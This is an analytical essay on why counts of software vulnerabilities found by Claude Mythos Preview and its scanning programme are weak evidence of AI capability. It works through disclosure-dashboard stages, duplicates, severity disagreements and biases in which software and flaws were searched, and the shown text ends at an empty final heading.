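# Vulnerability counts as evidence of AI capability

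## From a number of vulnerabilities to a claim about capability

A vulnerability count is the number of security flaws that an AI system has reportedly found in a piece of software. AI developers, security firms and software projects publish these counts, and readers commonly take them as a sign of how capable the system is. Two counts from spring 2026 concern Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April and at first gave only to selected partners. That month, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that version 150 of the Firefox browser contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. In May, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a post by the lead developer of curl, reported that the model had found one vulnerability in that data-transfer tool, which runs in phones, cars and servers worldwide.

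Mozilla judged the model a match for the world's best security researchers. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the number extraordinary. (A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's defenders.) curl's lead developer, however, saw no evidence that the model was markedly better at finding problems than earlier AI tools, and attributed the excitement mainly to marketing, but granted that the model might do better on other code.

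Both reports could be accurate, because the searches differed in the software, the people running them, the effort spent and the amount of searching others had already done. On its own, the figure of 271 shows that an early version of the model, working with Mozilla's tools and staff, found a great many vulnerabilities in one browser. The curl result alone is even less informative, because a single vulnerability could mean that the searcher was weak or that the code had few vulnerabilities.

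### Bugs, vulnerabilities and who decides

A bug is any error in a program, whether or not it affects security. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone break a security promise the software makes, such as that opening a video file will not let the file's author tamper with the computer's memory. A harmless bug can later become a vulnerability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) gives an example from FFmpeg, a library that decodes video. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice of a frame owns each block of the picture, and uses 65,535 to mean "no owner". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so this choice did no harm when it was made in 2003. A rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. An attacker could then build a frame with 65,536 slices, so that one slice was also numbered 65,535, which made the program write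 data outside the memory set aside for it.

A software project's maintainers, the people who run it, decide what counts as a vulnerability in it. Their decision also influences the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, the CVE Program's public register of known vulnerabilities. Each identifier in the list is called a CVE. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign CVEs should accept a supplier's judgement that a vulnerability exists, and many of those organisations are themselves suppliers. They should count two errors that do harm only in combination as one vulnerability, and should ask whether programmers could fix each problem independently. An advisory is a public notice of a vulnerability, with or without a CVE.

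Severity measures how much harm a vulnerability could do, usually on a scale of low, medium, high or critical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), for example, rates a vulnerability as high if ordinary browsing can trigger it, and as moderate if it also needs unusual and complex steps from the victim. Severity does not measure how hard the vulnerability was to find. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg vulnerability critical and doubted it would be easy to exploit, yet all reviewers and automated tests had missed it since 2010.

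### How a suspicion becomes a published vulnerability

Much of that automated testing was fuzzing, which means running a program on very many malformed inputs to make it fail. For FFmpeg, these inputs are millions of randomly generated video files. Fuzzing doesn't require understanding the source code, and it reaches some parts of a program much more easily than others. A language model can work from the code itself, but it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, splits up the work and checks its output.

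Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness, which places the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection. The model first ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to hold interesting bugs. A file of constants gets a 1, while a file that interprets raw data from the internet may get a 5. The harness then starts many copies of the model, beginning with the most promising files. The copies work on different files so that they don't return the same bug hundreds of times. Each copy reads the code, guesses where a vulnerability might be, runs the program to test the guess and repeats this as needed. It then either states that it found nothing or produces a report and a working demonstration. A final copy of the model receives the report, with a request to confirm that the bug is real and interesting.

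The AI system produces candidates, which are suspected vulnerabilities that no person has yet checked. People then triage the candidates, checking them for validity, duplication and severity. A candidate becomes a confirmed finding when a named party judges it real, and it matters who that party is. The report that curl's maintainers received listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", but it was the AI system that had confirmed them. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability, dismissed three as behaviour that the documentation already described, and classed the other as an ordinary bug.

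Anthropic (2026) describes two routes on its disclosure dashboard for reporting vulnerabilities in open-source projects. In one, an outside security firm reproduces the vulnerability, rates it and writes a report for the maintainers. In the other, Anthropic reports it to the maintainers directly, without that independent check. The maintainers decide whether they agree, write a fix and, if they choose, publish an advisory. The public usually learns the details last. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day disclosure deadline for anything reported before 2027, with shorter deadlines after that. Mozilla's process was shorter because the people searching for vulnerabilities and those fixing the browser worked for the same organisation.

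### Capability and output

A vulnerability count measures output, which is what somebody found and reported. Capability, by contrast, is what a system can find when the model, harness, budget and code are specified.

Researchers who evaluate AI systems make a similar distinction. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, and warns against treating one failed item as a missing capability. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) takes into account the demands of each task, because systems with similar overall scores can have very different capabilities. Both approaches need a list of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute chose the security puzzles and simulated attacks it used to test Mythos Preview, so it could see what the model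 failed to do (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Nobody has a list of the vulnerabilities in Firefox, so researchers can't see which ones a model missed, and they need other evidence to judge the difficulty of those it found.

Mozilla credits its results to better models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering their output. The 271 vulnerabilities are therefore the joint result of a model, a harness and a group of engineers. A strong result in one codebase (the source code of one software project) also may not carry over to the next. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems manage some difficult tasks and fail at other, simpler ones.

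### Five premises

Getting from a count to a capability takes five premises. People who cite the counts rarely write all of them down.

1. The findings are real and distinct. Otherwise the total includes the system's mistakes, or the same vulnerability several times over. This happens to careful counters: in November 2026 Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explained that three published totals had fallen, largely because many reported findings duplicated others.

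2. Nobody chose the software to flatter the result. If the searchers picked soft targets, or published only the projects where the search went well, the count describes those targets and gives little idea of what the system would do elsewhere. The choice need not be cynical. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in the handling of memory partly because such errors are easy to verify and partly because their team knew them well, and both are sensible reasons that still tilt the sample.

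3. The reader knows how much effort and human help the search took. Without that, a large budget looks the same as a good model. The run that found the most serious OpenBSD vulnerability in Carlini and colleagues' search cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. They warn that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, since no one could have known which run would succeed.

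4. The findings were hard. A long list of easy vulnerabilities is evidence of cheap, patient labour, which may be worth a lot to the maintainers. It does not separate a strong system from a weaker one that would have produced the same list.

5. Others had already searched the code well. The first competent searcher to enter a neglected codebase collects what almost anyone would have found. If this premise fails, the count mostly records the neglect.

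The last two depend on each other. Carlini and colleagues argue that constant auditing has removed almost all the trivial bugs from critical software, so those that remain must be hard to find. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the kind of auditing. If a fuzzer never reaches part of a program, years of fuzzing can miss a mistake there that any attentive reader of the code would notice. Prior scrutiny (the review, fuzzing and AI scanning a codebase has already had) also lowers the number of vulnerabilities found, so a low count could reflect either a weak model or a codebase with few bugs left. curl had been through years of fuzzing and several AI scans before Mythos Preview, and its lead developer says the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find.

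### The expected count

A little arithmetic shows how these premises enter the number. Call the vulnerabilities present in a codebase at a given moment, found or not, its stock, and let *S* be their number. For each vulnerability *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the chance that the search detects it, and *r*ᵢ the chance that, once the search has detected it, someone confirms and reports it. The expected count is then

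$$E[N] = \sum_{i=1}^{S} d_i \, r_i$$

The sum covers only real, distinct vulnerabilities, so it assumes the first premise; duplicates and false candidates that slip through triage would add to the count. The detections need not be independent of one another. The model affects the sum mainly through *d*ᵢ, which also depends on the harness, the budget, the human help and the difficulty of the vulnerability. The average of the *d*ᵢ is the expected recall, the share of the stock that the system is expected to find, which is much closer to what people mean by capability than the count is.

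Suppose every vulnerability in a codebase is equally hard to find, and each run of the model has an independent 2% chance of finding any given one. The probability that ten runs find a given vulnerability is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

| Case | Stock | Runs | Chance per run | Confirmed and reported | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 10 | 2% | 50% | 9 |
| Larger stock | 400 | 10 | 2% | 50% | 37 |
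| More runs | 100 | 100 | 2% | 50% | 43 |
| Full triage | 100 | 10 | 2% | 100% | 18 |
| Better model | 100 | 10 | 4% | 50% | 17 |
| Better model, most of the stock already fixed | 20 | 10 | 4% | 50% | 3 |

The first four rows all use the same model, but the count ranges from 9 to 43. Hiring enough people to check everything raises the total slightly more than doubling the model's chance of success on each run. In the last row, the better model finds a third as many vulnerabilities as the worse one did in the starting case, because earlier searchers had left so few to find.

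Real vulnerabilities are not equally hard to find. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like an ecologist's survey of species. Common species turn up early, and rare ones that took many attempts to find suggest that still rarer ones remain unseen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that in ecology, a sample contains only a proportion of the species that exist. Extra runs therefore bring diminishing returns, at a rate that depends on the mix of easy and hard vulnerabilities in the code.

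The triage term also matters in practice. Anthropic calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step in its own programme, and by 2 November 2026 outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates. With this backlog, adding a few reviewers can raise the number of confirmed findings without any change in the model.

### Why anyone should use counts

Controlled tests also have weaknesses, so relying on them instead of the counts would not remove the problem. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of their existing benchmarks, and that a model can do well on tests built on known vulnerabilities by remembering them. They saw signs of this when they asked the model to exploit a set of known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and, in a few cases, it referred to published walkthroughs. Because a previously unknown vulnerability has no published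 walkthrough, they decided to measure the model by having it search real software for new ones. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also describe this decision in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

This is a good argument even though the model has read about thousands of similar bugs, because human experts have too. curl's lead developer observes that AI tools find new instances of familiar kinds of error, but finding a new instance in code that others have searched carefully is still an achievement. The argument covers only vulnerabilities that were previously unknown, however. Anthropic's count of findings that outside firms judged valid includes some that duplicate earlier reports by other people, and the model could have remembered those.

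A second advantage of real software is that outsiders can check the results. Running a demonstration shows whether it crashes the program, and tools such as AddressSanitizer, which detects illegal memory use as a program runs, leave little room for argument about many of the crashes. Mozilla opened a small sample of its bug reports to the public. curl's lead developer published the whole report he had received, after his team had rejected most of its headline claims. For vulnerabilities that are still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short digital fingerprint that anyone can later check against the full document.

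Until that later date, though, outsiders have to take much on trust. In June, Schneier (2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*) called the company's refusal to release details a big problem, and Carlini and colleagues concede that a hash alone proves nothing about the contents of the file behind it. As the deadlines pass, the published details will let outsiders judge each finding. But the expected count also depends on the runs that found nothing and the projects that yielded little, which a list of findings doesn't show.

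## What is counted: candidates, confirmed findings, identifiers and patches

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gives a number for each stage between a candidate and a patch, which allows a fairly detailed test of the first premise, that the findings are real and distinct. The dashboard covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Much larger numbers come from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That total came from a survey of some of the partners. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German AI news site KIberblick, points out that the dashboard omits flaws that partners find and quietly fix in their own products.

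Journalists have sometimes confused the flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software with those found in open-source projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* placed more than 10,000 serious flaws in 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found the 10,000 in their own software, and gives separate, smaller figures for open-source projects.

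### The stages

As of 21 November 2026, the latest update was from 2 November. The May figures beside it come from the Anthropic update, the first version of Anthropic's dashboard, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
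| Judged valid by outside firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Identifiers | 88 findings with at least one | 733 identifiers |

Anthropic defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis about a vulnerability that its models produced, before triage. One bug can crash a program in several ways, so distinct crashes may come from the same bug. The number of candidates grows about as fast as Anthropic can run scans. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, the dashboard showed almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

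The total of 5,087 combines findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers with and without outside review. Six outside firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a review. Anthropic says that it and the firms have confirmed many bugs that they haven't had the capacity to report. The company sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything, and warns that these may include false positives. It still calls all 5,087 "vulnerabilities", although 63% of them went out with no independent check. Most of the 5,087 are therefore not among the 6,009, though a reader who sees the two figures together could easily assume they are.

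"Acknowledged" means that a maintainer responded, even if the response was a rejection. "Patched upstream" means that the project released a fix after the report went out, whether or not anyone replied or the report prompted the fix. The unit in the last row differs between May and November. In May, Anthropic counted findings that had an identifier, but in November it counted the identifiers themselves, 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which projects issue through the code-hosting site GitHub. One finding may have both a CVE and an advisory.

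### Valid, new and distinct

The true-positive rate of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real. It includes duplicates of earlier reports and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the threats the project tries to defend against. Anthropic includes them because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers respond. The company concedes that some verdicts may be wrong. The rate is a reasonable measure of whether the model invents bugs, but it is less useful for working out how many new vulnerabilities the model has found.

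Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a check of 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The dashboard's definition of a true positive includes duplicates, so 99% of these findings qualified, but only 88% were both real and new.

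Duplicates among Anthropic's own findings were more common than that. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites the company's October statement that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports. The November dashboard lists 3,225. If both figures count the same thing, Anthropic struck out about a third of those reports within a month, mostly as duplicates, after maintainers had already received them. The number of findings judged valid, 6,009, did not fall, and because "valid" includes duplicates, it may still count some vulnerabilities twice.

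EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that, as of 26 August, 5,008 findings had been reviewed and 4,576 (91.4%) judged valid. By November the number judged valid had risen by 1,433, but the number reviewed had risen by only 1,368. Even if every newly reviewed finding was valid, either the firms changed at least 65 earlier verdicts or Anthropic changed how it counts. The rise in the valid share to 94.2% is therefore poor evidence that the model's reports became more accurate.

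### What the ledger lets outsiders check

Alongside the totals, Anthropic keeps a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Most entries reveal little beyond a hash, which commits the company to one account of the finding.

Anthropic writes a document that gives the name of the project, the exact version and location of the flaw, the time of discovery, the severity ratings, a technical description, the steps to reproduce the problem and a separate hash of the demonstration that triggers the flaw. A standard function, SHA-3-512, turns this document into a 512-bit string. Changing a single character of the document gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that produces the same string. Anthropic publishes the string first and the document once the disclosure period is over,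 so that readers can compare them.

A match proves that the company has not rewritten the finding since it published the hash, for instance to raise its severity. But the proof only goes back to the day an outsider first saw the hash. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash.

The hashes also can't show that findings are distinct, because two descriptions of the same bug produce different hashes that both pass the check. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries, or 23%, as duplicates. These corrections are visible because the company never removes a hash from the ledger. Another 419 entries are marked "withdrawn", which is harder to interpret. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding or learns that the issue was already known, but also if someone edits the details, because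 the edited document needs a new hash and entry.

### VulnCheck's reconciliation

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has repeatedly compared the ledger with the dashboard. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its posts on the subject by advertising its products. KIberblick thinks this explains the sharp tone but doesn't make the numbers wrong. (KIberblick runs an AI vulnerability search of its own.)

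In September, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the published totals did not match. The dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger marked 202 as fixed. A separate list of CVEs had 70 entries, while the main ledger had 82. For GitHub advisories, the figures were 49 and 77. He suspected that an AI system had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough, but he had no direct evidence.

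Some of the mismatches look like delays. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* noted that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD operating system flaw and the only CVE that Anthropic named when it launched Glasswing. The November dashboard includes it. Anthropic also waits to list an identifier until the disclosure period has ended and the body that assigned it has published the record. But the gap between patched and fixed has grown, to 629 against 217. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so outsiders can't tell how the two differ.

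Garrity's follow-up, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is less careful. It describes all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", though for most of them the public can see little more than a hash, a date and perhaps a severity rating. It also treats the jump in duplicates as proof that other people found the bugs while Anthropic was withholding them. But Anthropic defines a "duplicate" as an entry that matches another of its own findings. Bugs that other people had already reported would appear among the 419 withdrawn entries.

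He also alleges that a fault in the ledger inflates the number of entries marked "disclosed". The dashboard total is 5,087, and his count is 4,866. The difference of 221 is close to the 217 entries marked fixed, so the dashboard total may simply include reports whose flaws the maintainers have since repaired. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Garrity had found 5,276 entries to be validated and unique. That figure is what remains after removing duplicates and withdrawals, and it includes the thousands of reports that no outside firm had checked.

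Anthropic had not responded to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the article appeared. It has generally pointed to the triage bottleneck and the long time it takes to create patches. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within their 90-day disclosure period, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Schneier found the low number odd and suspected something was wrong with the data.

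The first of those reasons has weakened over time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that by mid-November some of the reports rated high or critical had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. The company gave the maintainers another 30 days and plans to publish these reports from January 2027. The other two reasons still hold, and they make the number of patches a poor guide to the model's ability. A project with two volunteers may leave a real vulnerability unpatched for months. Garrity does not dispute that AI tools are good at finding vulnerabilities, but he objects to the gap between the announcements and the record.

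### From the reviewed findings to the rest

Since people have checked only a sixth of the candidates, any claim about the total needs an extrapolation. Anthropic made one in May. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical. The outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic applied the second rate to the whole group:

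$$6{,}202 \times \frac{1{,}094}{1{,}752} \approx 3{,}873$$

Anthropic concluded from this that the model was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" high or critical vulnerabilities in open-source code, even if it found no more. Anthropic inferred about 2,800 of these from 4,450 candidates that nobody had yet assessed.

The calculation assumes that the assessed candidates resembled the others. If reviewers had picked the 1,752 at random, the sampling error would be small, about 120 in either direction. But Anthropic did not describe how it or the firms chose which candidates within the group to assess first. They may have started with the clearest reports, or with those that had a working demonstration, in which case a smaller share of the rest would be confirmed. If the confirmation rate among the 4,450 unassessed candidates were half as high, the total would be about 2,500. The estimate could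 also be too low, if the firms began with the most heavily used projects and serious flaws in those projects were rarer or harder to confirm.

The May estimate stayed within one class of candidates, so it has much more support than multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% to get almost 35,800 real vulnerabilities. Anthropic sends the firms the candidates rated high or critical first. In May these made up 27% of all candidates but about 92% of those under review. Help Net Security's total of 1,900 reviews leaves only about 150 for the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings, fewer than one in a hundred. Subtracting one set of figures from the other suggests that about 140 of those 150 were valid, but a group that small, which was not chosen at random, can't represent nearly 17,000 others. The rate also includes duplicates, so even a representative rate would not give the number of distinct vulnerabilities.

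The rate also may not hold for unreviewed reports. According to VulnCheck, one project, curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities.

We can't tell from later figures whether the May estimate of 3,900 was right. In November the ledger contained 1,411 findings that outside firms had rated high or critical, but it leaves out confirmed findings that Anthropic has no current plan to report, and the firms are still working through the backlog.

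### Who decides the severity

Severity ratings matter because the most widely quoted counts are of high and critical vulnerabilities, and because the model usually rates its own findings first. Its ratings can look excellent or poor, depending on the comparison used.

The dashboard compares the model's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings and reports that 88.0% match exactly. Of the 1,430 findings that the model had rated high or critical, the firms put 1,373 (96%) in the same two classes. The model was worse at telling high from critical, and the firms upheld 170 of its 302 critical ratings. Yet in May, reviewers had confirmed a high or critical rating for only 69% of the valid findings that the model had put in those classes.

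The model may have become better at rating, but the sample has also changed. The November comparison covers only reviewed findings on the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or intends to report, and the company prioritizes serious ones. If a firm downgrades a finding to low, Anthropic has less reason to report it, so the disagreement may never enter the comparison.

Maintainers disagree with the model much more often. In September, Garrity found that among findings both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of the findings the model rated high or critical, the maintainers therefore put at most 56% in those classes, and fewer if they raised any that the model had rated lower. This sample is selective too, because a maintainer's rating typically comes from a published advisory, and most findings don't have one yet. Anthropic attributes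 such differences to project-specific rules that the model lacks when it rates a flaw. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view if they disagree.

Garrity reasonably objects that the ledger omits the inputs to CVSS, the industry's standard formula for scoring severity. With those inputs, readers could see whether the model had misunderstood the attack or the maintainers had merely applied a local rule.

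The maintainers' ratings aren't a neutral standard either. Christey and Martin, who ran well-known vulnerability databases, warned in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) that researchers may overstate the severity of what they find and software suppliers may understate it. They called this measurement bias, a term that also covers reporting something as a vulnerability without verifying that it is one.

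### One flaw, several identifiers

Christey and Martin also described selection bias and publication bias. Selection bias enters when researchers choose which software to examine and which kinds of flaw to look for, or when database maintainers choose which sources to monitor. Publication bias affects how much of the work becomes public. They gave the example of a researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems and then began to keep them private for commercial reasons. Anyone who counted disclosures might have concluded that the systems had become safer.

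Christey and Martin coined the term "abstraction bias" for bias that comes from the unit of counting. One database may give ten vulnerabilities a single identifier, while another gives them ten. Suppliers sometimes disclose the same vulnerability several times because several of their products contain the same borrowed code. Christey and Martin considered this bias the most common problem for people who analyse vulnerability statistics, because few of them know how the databases split and merge entries.

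The dashboard has examples of both. One finding in FreeBSD lets an ordinary user take control of the machine through two errors, one in terminal handling and one in memory management. Anthropic lists it as one finding, but it has two CVEs, which fits the CVE Program's test of whether programmers could fix each error independently. Merging occurs in FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, where a single GitHub advisory covers three findings. Two other advisories cover the same three findings, which also have four CVEs between them, for a total of seven identifiers.

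The 733 identifiers therefore can't be taken as 733 vulnerabilities. If every finding had at most one CVE and one GitHub advisory, the true number would be between 503 and 733, and the FreeRDP case shows that even this range may be too high. Counting identifiers can also give too low a number, because some maintainers fix a flaw without issuing an advisory and Mozilla puts many Firefox bugs under a single CVE.

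Garrity, an outsider who compiles his own list, had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, almost twice the 230 on the dashboard. He searches CVE records, GitHub advisories and changes to the Linux kernel as well as the ledger, so his list can include flaws that Anthropic's researchers reported outside this programme. VulnCheck compares the 442 with the 217 fixed entries in the ledger, although the first figure counts identifiers and the second counts repairs.

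People who reproduced the reviewed findings have provided good evidence that most of them are real. The evidence that the findings are distinct is much weaker, mainly because of the company's own correction in November. Anyone quoting a number from the dashboard should name the stage it belongs to.

| Stage | What the number measures | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | How many suspicions the models produced, which depends heavily on how much scanning Anthropic ran | Calling them vulnerabilities |
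| Reviewed by outside firms | How much triage the firms completed | Treating the reviewed candidates as a random sample |
| Judged valid by outside firms | How many reviewed findings the firms considered real | Reading "valid" as "new and distinct", or applying the rate to every candidate |
| Rated high or critical | One party's opinion of the possible harm | Leaving out who gave the rating, or taking severity for difficulty |
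| Ledger entries | How many descriptions Anthropic has committed itself to | Counting two descriptions of one bug as two bugs |
| Reported to maintainers | How many reports Anthropic sent and has not since struck out | Assuming that someone outside the company checked them all |
| Acknowledged | How many reports received any response | Taking a response for agreement |
| Patched | How many flaws the projects fixed after a report | Blaming the model for slow repairs, or crediting it with every fix |
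| CVEs and GitHub advisories | How many public records exist or await publication | Equating one record with one vulnerability |

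## Which software was searched and which findings were published

A list of real, distinct findings can still make a model look more capable than it is if the searchers chose easy software or didn't report failed searches. The second premise, that nobody chose the software to make the result look better, covers four choices: which projects to search, which parts of them to search, which kinds of flaw to look for, and which results to announce.

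### Which projects

In May, Anthropic described the targets of its scan as more than 1,000 open-source projects that together underpin much of the internet and much of the company's infrastructure. In the same announcement, it also described an effort to scan "thousands" of projects. In November, Anthropic still described the targets only as widely used open-source software. It has not published the list of projects, the rule it used to choose them, or the number in which its models found nothing.

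Readers can't work out that last number from the figures Anthropic publishes. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported findings to 281 projects, leaving more than 700 without a report. The models may have found nothing in some of those, but Anthropic had sent out fewer than 7% of its candidates by then, so others were probably still in the queue. By 2 November, 680 projects had received at least one report, and Anthropic gave no new figure for the number scanned.

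The missing information matters because the choice of projects can change the count as much as a better model would. Suppose a model finds 10% of the vulnerabilities in any project it searches. If it first searches 100 well-audited projects and its developer then adds 50 neglected ones with twice as many vulnerabilities each, the total count doubles even though the model has not changed.

| Projects searched | Number | Vulnerabilities in each | Share found | Count |
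|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well audited | 100 | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| Neglected | 50 | 40 | 10% | 200 |
| Both groups | 150 | 20 or 40 | 10% | 400 |

Adding the neglected projects doubles the count, although the model is no better. The average per project also rises, from 2 to 2.7, so dividing by the number of projects doesn't remove the problem. In practice the effect would probably be larger, since neglected code tends to contain easier vulnerabilities and the model would find a bigger share of them.

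Anthropic preferred widely used software, which should, if anything, have made its task harder because popular projects usually attract more reviewers, though popularity is only a rough guide to scrutiny. On 2 November, Anthropic's public list of CVEs from the scan had 95 entries covering 42 projects. The projects include OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel, which security researchers have studied for decades, and less prominent software such as MapServer, which draws maps for websites. Three projects account for 37 of the entries, with 13 in the cryptography library wolfSSL and 12 each in FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. The Linux kernel has two, and OpenSSL and PostgreSQL have one each.

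These differences don't prove that wolfSSL was an easier target than OpenSSL, since many findings are still secret or have no CVE. The wolfSSL total, at least, also depends on where people chose to look. In April, VulnCheck listed nine wolfSSL CVEs that credited Anthropic or its collaborators. Eight of them named Calif.io, an outside security firm that worked with Anthropic's researchers and was then running a "Month of AI-Discovered Bugs". wolfSSL would probably have fewer CVEs on the list if the firm had spent that month on another library.

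### Which parts of each project

A search rarely covers a project evenly. Carlini and colleagues started with the files that the model ranked highest, so early runs should find more than later ones. If a team searches the 100 most promising files in a project of 1,000 and finds 20 vulnerabilities, it can't conclude that the project contains 200. Totals are also hard to compare when one team searched only the highest-ranked files of 50 projects and another searched every file of five.

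Some researchers narrow the search further. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe using AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. They listed modules to examine and types of flaw, such as the use of memory that the program has already released, and prompted the model with the combinations. They found that a well-defined scope, together with running the program to test each suspicion, significantly reduced false reports. The scope also limits their results to the modules and flaw types on their lists, so we could conclude nothing from a model's failure to find anything else in XNU.

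### Which kinds of flaw

Anthropic classes 65 of the 95 CVEs on its list as one of three kinds of memory error: writing outside the space set aside for some data, reading outside it, or using memory after releasing it. These errors are so numerous partly because a computer can check them without human help.

One flaw on the list was in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program copied text into a 32-byte space without checking the text's length. In an ordinary build, a 40-byte text would overwrite whatever lay next to that space, and the program might carry on with no visible fault. AddressSanitizer requires an instrumented build, in which the compiler adds a check before each read or write. The build records which bytes the program may currently use and surrounds each block of data with a forbidden zone. When the program tries to write the 33rd byte, it stops and prints the type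 of error and the line of code responsible. When the model submits an input, a script can therefore confirm the error in seconds with no person involved.

Carlini and colleagues write that such tools separate real bugs from invented ones perfectly. They sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all were real. They concentrated on memory errors mainly because programmers write operating systems, browsers and other critical software in C and C++, which don't prevent such errors. Ease of checking was a lesser reason. A crash proves only that the program misused memory. Someone still has to decide whether an attacker could cause the crash in normal use and whether it violates any of the software's guarantees.

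A logic flaw is a mistake in what the code tells the program to do. Anthropic's list includes one in Gitea, a program for hosting source code, where a key meant for one repository could give access to data in another. Nothing crashes when this happens, so a reviewer can recognise the flaw only by knowing what the key was supposed to allow, and that may not be written down anywhere. A person has to spend time on each such candidate, and reviewers' time is Anthropic's scarcest resource.

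Published counts can depend heavily on which findings people manage to confirm. Suppose a model detects 100 memory errors and 100 logic flaws, and the people running it confirm 90 of the memory errors and 30 of the logic flaws. The published list will be 75% memory errors, although the model detected equal numbers of both. The list understates the model's ability to find logic flaws, but readers can't tell from the list alone whether the model found few of them or people confirmed few of them.

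Some logic flaws are easy to check once somebody has written down the rule they break. For example, a forged certificate proves the flaw if a cryptography library accepts it. This may help explain why seven of the 13 wolfSSL entries concern certificates, signatures and encryption, while only six are memory errors. People who search websites use different automatic checks and find a different mix of flaws. The Stack reports that more than 8,000 of the CVEs published worldwide in 2025, about one in six, were for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Only one of the 95 CVEs on Anthropic's list is for cross-site scripting.

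### Which results reach the public

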